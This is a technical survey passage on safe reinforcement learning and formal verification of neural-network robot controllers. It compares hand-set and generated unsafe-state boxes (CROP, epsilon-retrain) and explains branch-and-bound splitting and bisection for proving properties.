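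One remedy is to go back more than one step, but the program would then have to identify which of several actions was the mistake. Retrain areas do not require this, but they still start from the state just before the event. For the braking vehicle, every episode that begins there ends in a crash, so the controller can learn little from these episodes.

### When several actions are unsafe

A generated property forbids only the action that the controller took. CROP's robot has six actions: driving forward, turning left or right on the spot, turning left or right while moving, and standing still. With an obstacle straight ahead, driving forward causes a collision, and both moving turns may too. If the robot collided while driving forward, the property forbids only driving forward, so a controller that makes a moving turn into the obstacle in every state of the new box has a violation rate of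 zero.

Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and conclude that hand-set properties remain crucial where more than one action is unsafe. In principle, further collisions can cover the other unsafe actions, since a collision during a left turn adds a box that forbids turning left. In CROP, though, the buffer can hold both boxes only if both collisions happen in the same episode.

Too many boxes can also be a problem. With moving obstacles, the robot can collide during any of its six actions, including standing still. Suppose six collisions produce the same box, each time with a different forbidden action. For every state in the box, the controller's choice breaks exactly one of the six properties. The average violation rate is one sixth whatever the controller does, so the penalty no longer distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. A designer can check a short list of hand-set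 properties for such conflicts before training, but generated boxes appear and grow during training, so the program would have to check for conflicts as it runs.

### When nearby states are not unsafe

All three methods assume that states close to an unsafe one are also dangerous. Marzari and colleagues state this assumption in the ε-retrain paper and name power grids as an exception. In their grid task, the controller reschedules generators to meet demand and receives 18 values, such as power flows and charge levels. A grid responds to changes highly non-linearly, so two states with similar values can behave very differently. For this task, they set w to 0 and stored the exact state before each violation instead of a box around it.

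Merging can reintroduce the assumption. With a w of 0 and a β of 0.03, two exact states that differ by at most 0.03 in every input still count as similar, and the smallest box around them can be up to 0.03 wide in each input. That is wider than the initial boxes in any of the other tasks. For the areas to consist of exact states, merging must be off or β must also be 0.

For a robot, the assumption is more plausible but still depends on the input. If the reading from the front beam is slightly shorter, the obstacle is nearer, so driving forward is still wrong. But a slightly different reading from a beam at the edge of a doorway may mean the robot now fits through.

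A program could test the assumption directly with a simulator that can start from chosen states, which ε-retrain requires. It would draw random states from the box, start the simulation in each, carry out the forbidden action and record whether the cost signal fires. If the signal fired in all of 100 trials, then with 95% confidence at most about 3% of the states the program could have drawn would be harmless. The result would cover only states that the simulator can set up, and the program would have to repeat the test after every merge that enlarges the box.

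## Training results with hand-set and generated neighbourhoods

Four published studies report results from training controllers with these neighbourhoods. Two appeared in 2023, one introducing fixed-size boxes and the other on CROP. The ε-retrain study followed in 2024, and Marzari and colleagues presented it at a conference in May 2025. In the fourth, a journal paper from September 2025, Marzari and colleagues conclude that penalties based on the violation rate lead to fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods. Marzari's thesis describes the experiments in a section with the same title as the journal paper.

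### The robot's task

In the 2025 experiments, a simulated TurtleBot3 has to reach random goals without a map. Its controller receives 22 laser readings and the distance and heading of the goal. An episode lasts at most 500 steps. The robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. At every other step, its reward is the distance it has moved closer to the goal, minus a small constant that favours short paths. One 4-by-4-metre arena has fixed obstacles, and another arena has cylinders that move to random positions. A third arena, used only for testing, measures 6 by 6 metres and has both kinds of obstacle.

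Because the robot can drive through obstacles, a shortcut through one pays off unless something discourages it. Marzari compared five ways of doing so. All of them build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm that keeps each update of the controller small:

- a fixed penalty of 1 for every collision
- CROP, where the penalty is the estimated violation rate
- Lagrangian PPO, with a cost limit equal to the average cost under the fixed penalty
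- RCPO, which adds a Lagrangian penalty to the reward
- P3O, whose penalty depends on how far the estimated cost is from a limit

A violation rate cannot exceed 1, so CROP never penalises a collision more heavily than the fixed penalty does. Any advantage CROP has therefore cannot come from harsher penalties.

### Violation penalties against fixed penalties

With fixed obstacles, CROP's controllers finished training with a violation rate about 4.5 percentage points lower than controllers trained with the fixed penalty. They also reached more goals and collided less. CROP's violation rate was 3.6 points lower than P3O's, 2.4 lower than RCPO's and 1.3 lower than Lagrangian PPO's. Those three methods kept the cost below its limit, but their robots never learned to navigate well.

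CROP took longer than the others to reduce collisions. According to Marzari, this is because the program first has to encounter different kinds of unsafe behaviour and collect properties for them.

Comparing violation rates between methods needs some caution, because during training the program scored each method on a different set of boxes, generated from its own controllers' collisions. The goal and collision counts do not have this problem.

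Marzari also tested correcting for CROP's dependence on earlier collisions by adding the controller's action probabilities and the training step to the state. The robot learned more slowly with these extra inputs, so the main comparisons omit them.

In the earlier study by Marchesini and colleagues, the robot had 11 laser beams. The violation penalty used hand-set boxes plus one fixed-size box after each collision. The researchers took the best model from each of ten training runs and tested it in an arena it had never seen. The table gives means and standard deviations, and its last column divides the mean cost by the mean number of goals:

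| Training | Goals reached | Cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Fixed penalty | 6.4 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 2.5 | 7.3 |

Training with the violation penalty led to lower cost and more goals reached than training with the fixed penalty. The difference in cost, 7.6, is 2.9 times its standard error, and differences of more than about two standard errors are unlikely to be due to chance. Lagrangian PPO had almost the same cost as the violation penalty but reached a third as many goals.

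The formal check after training was less conclusive. Marchesini and colleagues used ProVe to compute the violation rates for their three main properties and added them up. With moving obstacles, the sums were 0.31 for the violation penalty and 0.44 for the fixed penalty. With stationary obstacles, they were 1.11 and 1.21. The table gives no unit. If the results for the three properties vary independently, the differences between the two penalties are only 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors.

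With fixed obstacles, controllers trained without a penalty scored 1.24, only slightly worse than the others, but they collided more often. The check can miss differences in the few states the robot visits or in states outside all three boxes.

### Hand-set boxes against generated boxes

The comparisons so far tested the effect of adding a violation penalty. In the 2025 experiments, Marzari instead varied the boxes the penalty used and kept the training algorithm the same. One group of controllers trained with 15 hand-set properties, another with the same properties plus one fixed-size box per collision, and a third with CROP's boxes alone. In the arena with fixed obstacles, CROP's controllers reached the most goals and had the fewest collisions by the end of training.

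This is the most direct evidence for generated boxes, but it consists of learning curves from a single arena. It also does not show which part of CROP helped, because no group used CROP's buffer without merging. The benefit may come from storing several collisions per episode rather than from merging their boxes. No group combined CROP's boxes with the hand-set ones either.

The 2023 paper on CROP includes a formal check. Marzari and colleagues trained ten controllers per method and arena, this time with 21 laser beams all around the robot. They then measured how often each controller broke five hand-set properties. The figures are mean violation rates in per cent:

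| Forbidden action | CROP, moving obstacles | Hand-set, moving | CROP, fixed obstacles | Hand-set, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Right turn on the spot | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Left turn on the spot | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Right turn while moving | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Left turn while moving | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.66 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.89 |

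CROP has the lower sum in both arenas, but the standard deviations overlap for almost every property. They range from 0.07 to 0.2, while most of the differences between the two methods are below 0.1. If the five properties vary independently, the sums differ by 1.4 standard errors with moving obstacles and 0.9 with fixed ones. If runs that do badly on one property tend to do badly on the others, the differences are even less certain. Ten runs are too few to tell whether CROP or the hand-set properties did better on this check.

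Both did better than the fixed penalty, whose sums were 2.17 and 2.58. CROP's advantage over the fixed penalty is about five standard errors in each arena, and remains above two standard errors even if the five properties vary together. The check therefore supports penalising the violation rate, but hardly distinguishes between the two sources of boxes.

The evaluation should have favoured the hand-set group, which trained on much the same properties, so CROP's result is better than it looks. The hand-set controllers did better on both turns on the spot, probably because a TurtleBot3 cannot hit a fixed obstacle by turning on the spot. Collisions during these turns are rare, so CROP seldom generates a property that forbids the turns, while a hand-set property penalises them anyway. If so, CROP's higher violation rates on these turns are weak evidence of danger, at least with fixed obstacles.

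### The unseen arena

The largest difference between hand-set and generated boxes appeared when Marzari and colleagues tested the CROP study's controllers in a new arena:

| Training | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Hand-set properties | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

The difference between CROP's cost of 1.8 and the hand-set controllers' cost of 84.9 is far too large to be chance. But the fixed penalty, which uses no boxes, had a cost of 2.4, which is 1.8 standard errors above CROP's. Most of the gap therefore exists because the hand-set controllers failed, rather than because CROP did unusually well.

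The hand-set properties probably left too many collisions without a penalty. In Marchesini and colleagues' training runs, an unsafe state matched fewer than one hand-set property on average, so some collisions received no penalty. They fixed this by adding a box after each collision, but the controllers trained with hand-set properties in the CROP study did not have these extra boxes.

The obstacles may have made matters worse, because a robot inside one can keep adding to the cost until it leaves. A controller that has never learned to get out could accumulate a large cost in a few episodes. In the formal check, the same controllers violated the five hand-set properties on less than half a per cent of the boxes' volume, so their mistakes in the new arena must have been mostly outside those boxes, or in small parts of them that the robot kept visiting.

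The costs in this table are not comparable with those from the earlier study, where the fixed penalty led to a cost of 25.5 instead of 2.4. The robots had different sensors, and the earlier robot's did not cover all directions.

### Box shape, and a task without hand-set boxes

Marchesini and colleagues also compared two ways of shaping the boxes in the arena with fixed obstacles. One used the same width w for every input. The other gave each input its own width and let the goal lie anywhere. Separate widths led to better controllers.

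They attribute this to the wide intervals for the goal, which let the penalty cover a dangerous situation across many goal positions. In a box of constant width, the goal stays close to one position. The violation rate then shows, for example, whether the controller drives into the wall when the goal is straight behind it, but not whether it does so when the goal is to the left.

Constant widths still gave better results than the fixed penalty. This matters for machines whose designers cannot justify a separate width for each input, and for generated boxes, which start with the same width everywhere.

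The drone experiment, on the standard simulated task Safe-DroneRun, used only generated boxes of size 0.05. Over ten runs, training with these boxes gave a better balance of reward and cost than the fixed penalty or Lagrangian PPO. Lagrangian PPO earned less reward and had trouble keeping cost below its limit of 20. Crude generated boxes can therefore be useful in a task with complicated dynamics, though the experiment leaves open how well hand-set boxes would have worked.

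### Sampled decisions reported as collisions

Some of the most striking numbers in these papers do not count events in the simulator. Marzari converts CROP's advantage of 4.5 percentage points over the fixed penalty into 1,350 fewer collisions. The calculation takes three properties, with 10,000 sampled states each:

0.045 × 3 × 10,000 = 1,350.

These are states in which the program queried the network for an action. The robot never visited them, and no collisions occurred. The number of collisions counted as avoided depends on the number of samples, and would have been 2,700 for the same controllers with 20,000 samples per property.

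The CROP paper does the same with 200,000 sampled states and calculates 11,740 fewer collisions than with the fixed penalty in the arena with fixed obstacles. The real collision counts were much smaller. Marzari and colleagues set the cost limit for Lagrangian PPO to the average cost of the penalty-based methods, which was 5 with fixed obstacles and 12 with moving ones. Marchesini and colleagues describe their equivalent figures, 1,320 and 2,760, as reductions in unsafe policy decisions, which is accurate if the reader knows the decisions were sampled.

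In the arena with fixed obstacles, CROP's controllers had a violation rate 5.87 percentage points lower than the fixed-penalty controllers, but only 0.09 points lower than the hand-set ones. As in the formal check, switching from a fixed penalty to a violation penalty made more difference than generating the boxes instead of setting them by hand.

### Restarting episodes in generated boxes

ε-retrain uses generated boxes as starting points for new episodes. The evidence for it rests on many more runs. Marzari and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each combination of eight methods and four tasks, 1,600 in total. The methods were PPO and its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), each with and without the Lagrangian method, and each of those with and without ε-retrain.

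For the Lagrangian versions, they measured the share of training steps during which the controller violated its constraint:

| Task | PPO | PPO with ε-retrain | TRPO | TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Robot navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, two tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, ε-retrain greatly reduced violations during training. By the end, however, all the methods stayed within their limits, and the ordinary Lagrangian controllers earned higher rewards. Marzari and colleagues suggest that breaking the constraint early lets a controller explore more and find faster ways to run.

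The reduction matters more when a violation during training does more harm. It could be decisive for a real machine, but ε-retrain works only in a simulator, where a violation damages nothing. For most uses, the final controller matters more than violations during training.

In navigation, ε-retrain barely changed the final cost of the Lagrangian controllers, but they learned to navigate better with it. Without the Lagrangian method, PPO with ε-retrain had a lower cost and a higher reward than plain PPO. TRPO ended with the same cost either way, but with ε-retrain it learned to avoid collisions sooner and earned more reward.

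In the power grid task, ε-retrain increased violations under both algorithms. Part of the increase may come from the starting states, since an episode that begins just before a violation is likely to include one even if the controller acts well. Marzari and colleagues also attribute the increase to training during instability, and report that their controllers eventually learned to manage the grid while the ordinary Lagrangian ones did not. We can learn little about neighbourhood size from this task, because ε-retrain stored exact states here instead of boxes.

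Marzari and colleagues formally checked the navigation controllers on three retrain areas. ε-retrain had the lower average violation rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. The clearest absolute improvement was for PPO in the third area, where the rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22%. In the same area, ε-retrain slightly raised TRPO's rate, from 0.8% to 1%. The table gives no standard deviations, and several differences are tiny, such as 0.014% against 0.015%.

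The areas also came from the training of the ε-retrain controllers, which may have started many episodes in or near them. The check shows that these controllers learned from training in such areas, but it is weaker evidence about areas where they had not trained.

Marzari and colleagues then put two of the TRPO controllers on a real TurtleBot3 and tested them in difficult situations, some with part of the laser's view blocked. The controller trained with ε-retrain took longer, safer paths where the other drove straight into a collision. This shows that the behaviour can carry over from the simulator, but we can't estimate how often it does from a few selected situations.

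None of the ε-retrain experiments included hand-set neighbourhoods. They compare training with generated boxes to training without any.

### What each approach costs

Hand-set properties take engineering work before training, and adding more of them does not necessarily prevent more collisions. In the 2025 comparison, training with 15 properties still led to more collisions than training with CROP's boxes. Generated boxes replace much of this work, but the designer still has to choose the initial width, the similarity threshold, the danger interval and the number of sampled states, and supply a cost signal. Marzari and colleagues tuned the number of samples for CROP, and using the method on a new robot may require similar tuning, with a full training run for each setting tried.

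Every comparison also depends on the quality of the hand-set properties. Marzari and Marchesini co-wrote all four studies, and their group chose both the method under test and the hand-set properties it was compared with. This is normal in research on new methods, but a different engineer might have written better properties. A replication by another group, with its own robot and properties, would be more informative than further runs of the same setup.

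CROP needs more unsafe events than the algorithm of Marchesini and colleagues. Their algorithm compares the current state with the hand-set boxes, so it can penalise a controller that tends to choose the wrong action in a dangerous place even when no collision follows. CROP has to wait for the cost signal, which is why it started slowly in the 2025 experiments. Marchesini and colleagues also found the safety advantage of violation penalties more evident when episodes continued after a collision, because the robot then met more unsafe situations, each of which could damage a real robot.

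Computation is a minor cost for both, as long as the program estimates the violation rate by sampling. A thousand unsafe events then add about a minute to training, compared with almost 44 hours if ProVe computed each rate. The 2025 study guarantees that an estimate is within t of the true rate, except with probability δ, if the number of samples m satisfies

m ≥ (3/t²) ln(2/δ).

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, this requires about 6,360 samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with 1,060, so the 10,000 samples in the experiments are more than enough for a training penalty.

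Generated boxes cover more of the unsafe states the robot encounters. In both CROP studies, many more properties applied at each collision than with hand-set boxes, and the number grew during training. Part of this difference is automatic, because a program that draws a box around every unsafe state will always have at least one that applies. The count also excludes any danger the robot has not yet encountered, which only a hand-set property can cover.

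In every study that reported a final audit, the researchers returned to hand-set conditions for it. CROP's controllers were checked against the five hand-set properties, and the retrain areas needed speed limits, which were added afterwards. Hand-set conditions are hard to avoid because each training run produces different boxes, and a fair comparison requires the same boxes for all controllers.

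Marzari and colleagues describe the CROP audit as providing formal guarantees, but these cover only the size of the unsafe share, for example an average of 0.09% for driving forward among moving obstacles. Because that average is above zero, at least one of the ten controllers still drives forward somewhere in the box, and a verifier would find that this controller violates the property.

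## Splitting a neighbourhood when the verifier cannot decide

A verifier often finds neither a proof nor a counterexample on a large box, because its bounds on the controller's outputs are too loose. It can then split the box into smaller ones and check each separately. This is the usual remedy for an undecided property, and it often works, but the number of boxes can become too large to manage.

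### Why a cut tightens the bounds

Take a network with one input x and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.2.

Let x range from −1 to 1, and let the property be that y never exceeds 0. The property holds because the two ReLU terms add up to |x|, which is at most 1, so y is at most −0.2. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, as if x could be 1 and −1 at the same time. Each term can reach 1, so the upper bound on y is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the verifier cannot decide whether the property holds.

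Cutting the interval at 0 removes this impossible case:

| Interval for x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Both halves pass, and together they cover the whole interval, so the proof is complete.

The cut does not have to fall exactly at 0. The upper bound on any piece containing 0 is its width minus 1.2, so such a piece passes if it is narrower than 1.2. A cut at 0.5 leaves a piece from −1 to 0.5 with a bound of 0.3, so the verifier has to cut that piece again.

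Tighter bounds can also make the cut unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves y ≤ −0.2 on the whole interval. Modern verifiers use linear bounds like these, but the bounds are looser on larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, explains that cutting helps there too, because linear functions approximate a network more closely on a smaller box.

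### Branch and bound

The general procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Put the whole neighbourhood on a list of open boxes.
2. Take a box from the list and bound the network's outputs over it.
3. If the bounds rule out a violation, discard the box. If they prove a violation, or if a test point in the box violates the property, stop and report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, choose an input, cut the box in two along it, and put both pieces on the list.
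5. Repeat from step 2. If the list is empty, the property holds.

ProVe, the tool for measuring violation rates, splits boxes in much the same way, but it keeps splitting after finding a violation because it has to add up the unsafe volume.

The test points in step 3 can save a lot of work. If the constant in the example were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the property would be false, and cutting could never prove it. Running the network once at x = 1 gives y = 0.1, which disproves the property.

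Splitting does not change the property. The pieces contain exactly the states of the original box, and each must meet the same postcondition, so the property holds on the box if and only if it holds on every piece. Merging two boxes usually adds states, and changing the property's limits adds or removes them, so both change what a proof covers. If the verifier runs out of time with boxes still on the list, it has proved the property only on the pieces it discarded.

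### Choosing which input to cut

Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

shows how much the choice of input matters. With both inputs between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 2, too high to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. After one cut, the upper bounds are:

| Cut | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ at 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
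| x₂ at 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cutting x₂ completes the proof, because x₂ caused the slack. Cutting x₁ leaves a piece whose bound is no better than before.

The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. It gives no way to choose between x₁ and x₂, whose edges are equally long, and it does badly on boxes with very unequal widths. In the five-sensor hazard box described earlier, the two goal inputs have intervals of width 2, and the beams have intervals of width 0.05. The rule would halve both goal inputs six times before it cut any beam, which can produce 4,096 pieces. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a more careful rule, which estimates the bounds that would result from cutting each input and makes the most promising cut.

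The order in which a verifier examines the open boxes can also matter. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) replaces the usual breadth-first order with a method for selecting the next subproblem. A good order helps most when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to cover every piece whatever the order.

### Cutting on neuron states

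A verifier can split on a ReLU unit instead of an input's interval, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. This is useful only for ambiguous units, whose input can be positive or negative within the box.

In the first example, this is the same as cutting x at 0, because the units take x directly as input. In the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the only ambiguous unit is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is on when x₁ is larger than x₂. The boundary between on and off is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, which no set of boxes can follow exactly. The output is x₁ on one side and x₂ on the other, so a single cut along the diagonal proves that the output never exceeds 1.

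Splitting the inputs cannot prove this with interval arithmetic, because any piece that includes x₁ = 1 has an upper bound of 1 plus the width of its x₂ interval. If the limit in the property were 1.01, splitting x₂ alone would take at least 100 pieces, and if the limit were exactly 1, the procedure would never finish.

Splitting on neuron states always terminates, because the splits form a tree whose leaves are on-off patterns (*Learning to Split*, 2025), and a network has only finitely many of those. But the method relies on units that are linear in each state, and some controllers use smooth units such as tanh or sigmoid. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that splitting on neurons cannot give a complete verifier for smooth units, whereas splitting the inputs works with any kind of unit.

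Splitting an input's range tightens the bounds in every layer, while splitting on a neuron may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that well-chosen input splits are highly effective on small problems with few inputs. Many controllers are small and have few inputs, unlike image classifiers.

### How the number of boxes grows

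Halving the range of every input once turns one box into 2ⁿ boxes, where n is the number of inputs. This gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 4.2 million for the 22 inputs of the robot in the ε-retrain experiments. Branch and bound often needs far fewer because it splits only the boxes that the verifier cannot decide.

In some cases, however, it cannot avoid most of these cuts. Suppose a network adds up n copies of the first example, one for each input, and the property is that the total never exceeds 0. With interval arithmetic, an input that still runs from −1 to 1 contributes 0.8 to the upper bound, and an input cut at 0 contributes −0.2. After cuts in k of the inputs, the bound on a piece is

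0.8(n − k) − 0.2k = 0.8n − k,

so a piece passes only when at least 80% of its inputs have been cut:

| Inputs | Cuts needed per piece | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 8 | 256 |
| 20 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 30 | 24 | 16,777,216 |

Cutting in other places would not help. The pieces must cover all 2ⁿ corners of the original box. A piece that contains a corner reaches −1 or 1 in every input, so each input contributes at least −0.2 to the piece's bound, and an input that spans the full interval contributes 0.8. The piece can therefore pass only if at most a fifth of its inputs span the full interval. It then contains at most 2^(0.2n) corners, so covering them all takes at least 2^(0.8n) pieces.

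Linear bounds would prove this property without any cuts. But finding a violation is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Some verifiers therefore limit the number of cuts, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes. A verifier that reaches the limit must return "unsure".

### Refining a grid over all states

Some proofs must cover the whole state space rather than one neighbourhood. A program then divides the space into a grid of small boxes, or cells, and checks a condition in each. If the grid is uniformly fine, most of its cells cover states where a coarser grid would be enough.

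Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, refine the grid only where a check fails. They verify controllers for machines subject to random disturbances. Their proofs rely on a certificate, a second neural network that assigns a number V to every state. Broadly, V has to fall on average at every step until the machine reaches its target. The program tests this at one point per cell and adds a safety margin to cover the rest of the cell:

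expected V after the step < lowest V in the cell − τK,

where τ is the cell size and K limits how quickly the values can change from one state to the next.

Suppose the lowest V in a cell is 5, the expected value after the step is 4.9, and K is 20. With τ = 0.01, the margin is 0.2, and the check fails because 4.9 is above 4.8. With τ = 0.004, the margin is 0.08, and the check passes. Badings and colleagues call the first result a soft violation, because a finer grid may remove it. If V is 5 at the tested point and its expected value after the step is 5.1, the violation is hard, because the certificate is wrong at that state and no grid can fix it.

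The program sends any hard violations back to training, which adjusts both the certificate and the controller. If there are only soft violations, it splits the cells where they occur and checks only the new cells. It uses the size of each violation to estimate how small the new cells should be.

In a grid of a million cells over three state variables, halving the cell width along each variable would produce eight million cells. If only 1% of the cells fail, splitting just those would produce 80,000 new ones. On a task with three state variables, Badings and colleagues found that local refinement reduced the number of points by several orders of magnitude. They did not test tasks with more variables, where the exponential growth in the number of cells would be a bigger problem.

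### Training on boxes instead of states

A controller can also be built to take the same action everywhere in a cell. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) does this by giving the network the lower and upper ends of the cell's intervals instead of the exact state. Running the network once then gives the action for the whole cell, so the verifier doesn't need to bound the network's outputs. The verifier uses a model of the machine's motion to work out which cells can follow which, and checks the property on the resulting graph. If the check fails, the program splits the cells where it failed and resumes training.

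One of Jin and colleagues' examples is Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. The property is that the car always reaches the hilltop. If the property fails in the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, the program splits the position interval at 0.1 and leaves the velocity interval alone. It splits only the inputs that appear in the property, because halving all n inputs would produce 2ⁿ cells each time. This can miss an input that matters. Whether the car reaches the hilltop also depends on its velocity, but for this property the velocity intervals stay as wide as they were in the initial grid.

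Unlike in branch and bound, splitting here changes the controller, because the controller's inputs are the ends of the cells. The property stays the same, but a proof for the old controller does not apply to the new one, so training and verification have to alternate.

Jin and colleagues verified all 16 of their combinations of network and property, from six control tasks. For conventionally trained controllers, they used a tool called Verisig 2.0, which proved 8 of the 16. Verisig did not support the property in six of the remaining cases, so the comparison overstates the disadvantage of conventional training. It could not decide the other two, and simulations found real violations in both.

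The clearest advantage is that network size hardly affects verification time. When Jin and colleagues increased the Mountain Car network from 16 to 200 units per layer, the time to check the hilltop property rose from 27 seconds to 29, while Verisig's time on the conventional controllers rose from 46 seconds to about an hour. The number of cells still affects verification time, and a task with four state variables, balancing a pole on a cart, took 54 minutes.

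The controllers earned about as much reward as conventional ones. Their reward also fell less under moderate sensor noise, because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same cell as the correct one.

### How large should a region be?

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the set of starting states into regions before repairing a controller (*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, 2023). A verifier first tries to prove that every run from a region succeeds. They then adjust the network to fix the failing regions without breaking the proved ones. A large region is less likely to pass because a single bad starting state makes it fail and because the bounds are looser. Smaller regions, however, require more verifier calls.

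In one task, an underwater vehicle has to stay within a set range of distances from a pipe for 30 seconds. Dividing the starting distances into steps of 0.1 metres and the headings into steps of 1 degree gave 2,000 regions. The verifier took an average of 233 seconds per region, or about 130 hours of processor time in total. Halving both step sizes would quadruple the number of regions, and the total time would also quadruple if the average time per region stayed the same.

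Lu and colleagues took the partition as given and did not compare region sizes, but their results suggest that the regions were too large for the verifier. They also simulated 100 runs from each region:

| Underwater vehicle | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 141 | 173 |
| Not proved, no failure found | 963 | 1,661 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 |

The repair removed all the observed failures from 730 regions, but the number of proved regions rose by only 32. The published repair rate of 81.4% counts regions that had no failures in 100 simulated runs after the repair, and most of these regions still lack a proof. Either smaller regions or a verifier with tighter bounds might have made many of them provable, but the experiment does not show which would have helped more.

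### Is the box or the controller at fault?

If a region fails verification because the controller fails somewhere inside it, splitting can separate the safe part from the unsafe part but cannot prove the whole region safe. If the region fails because the bounds are loose, retraining the controller may waste time. Simulating runs from the unproved regions helps to tell these cases apart.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) splits neighbourhoods on a large scale, for controllers that are decision trees rather than neural networks. A decision tree chooses an action by comparing one input at a time with a threshold, so the verifier can get the points where the action changes directly from the thresholds instead of searching for a good place to split.

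For Mountain Car, they took six controllers and divided the starting positions into 1,024 regions for each. The verifier had to prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps, and it failed to do so for 2,737 of the 6,144 regions. König and colleagues then simulated 1,024 runs from every region. In 2,698 of the unproved ones, at least one run missed the goal. Loose bounds can therefore account for at most 39 of the failed proofs. Lu and colleagues' data allow the same comparison:

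| Task | Unproved regions | Failing run found | No failing run found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, decision trees | 2,737 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| Mountain Car, neural network | 534 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Underwater vehicle, neural network | 1,859 | 48.2% | 51.8% |

In both Mountain Car studies, an unproved region nearly always indicates a real fault in the controller, although the studies used different controllers and verifiers. For the underwater vehicle, it does so about half the time.

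On the pole-balancing task, König and colleagues found that the size of the box matters. They took the part of the starting box that led to the first reported failure, cut it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes passed the step at which the original proof had failed, so the reported failure at that step was an artefact of the approximation. Those controllers could still fail at a later step, so this does not prove them safe for the full 200 steps.

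The looseness builds up slowly, with the computed box typically at most 0.02% too wide in a single step. But if the box extends even slightly past one of the tree's thresholds, the verifier must also follow a piece on which the controller takes a different action, and these extra pieces add up over many steps. The starting box is also harder to cover with small pieces because it has four dimensions, whereas the Mountain Car regions vary only in position.

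Simulating before splitting makes sense because a single failing run rules out a proof for the whole region. Simulation is also faster than verification, which took 33 minutes per region on average in Lu and colleagues' Mountain Car experiment. But the controller may still be at fault even if no run fails. One of König and colleagues' pole-balancing controllers failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, and 1,000 runs would miss a fault this rare more than 99.9% of the time.

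## Finding the largest neighbourhood that can be proved safe

A designer who does not know how large to make a neighbourhood can fix the postcondition and have a program search for the largest box on which a verifier can still prove it. The result is a number, such as the distance at which a robot starts to drive towards an obstacle, which is more informative than a verdict on one box.

### Bisection on a single width

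Suppose a robot must not drive forward when its front reading lies between 0 and w. Its controller drives forward at every reading above 0.065, but the designer doesn't know this. Bisection finds the limit as follows:

1. Find a width at which the verifier proves the property and a larger one at which it finds a counterexample.
2. Run the verifier at the midpoint.
3. If it proves the property, replace the smaller width with the midpoint. If it finds a counterexample, replace the larger one.
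4. Repeat from step 2 until the two widths are close enough, and report the smaller one.

Starting from 0 and 0.16, four calls narrow the limit down to between 0.06 and 0.07:

| Width tested | Answer | The limit lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | counterexample | 0 and 0.08 |
| 0.04 | proved | 0.04 and 0.08 |
| 0.06 | proved | 0.06 and 0.08 |
| 0.07 | counterexample | 0.06 and 0.07 |

A proof for one box also covers any smaller box inside it, and a counterexample also applies to any larger box that contains it. The answer can therefore change only once as w grows, from safe to unsafe, and each verifier call rules out half of the remaining range.

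Reducing a range of size D to a tolerance t takes log₂(D/t) calls, rounded up. In the example, a tolerance of 0.001 takes 8 calls, while increasing w from 0 in steps of 0.001 would take 66. Ten more calls make the result about a thousand times more precise. Calls usually take longer on wider boxes. They can also take longer near the limit, where the controller satisfies the property only narrowly, so the verifier needs tight bounds and may have to split the box many times.

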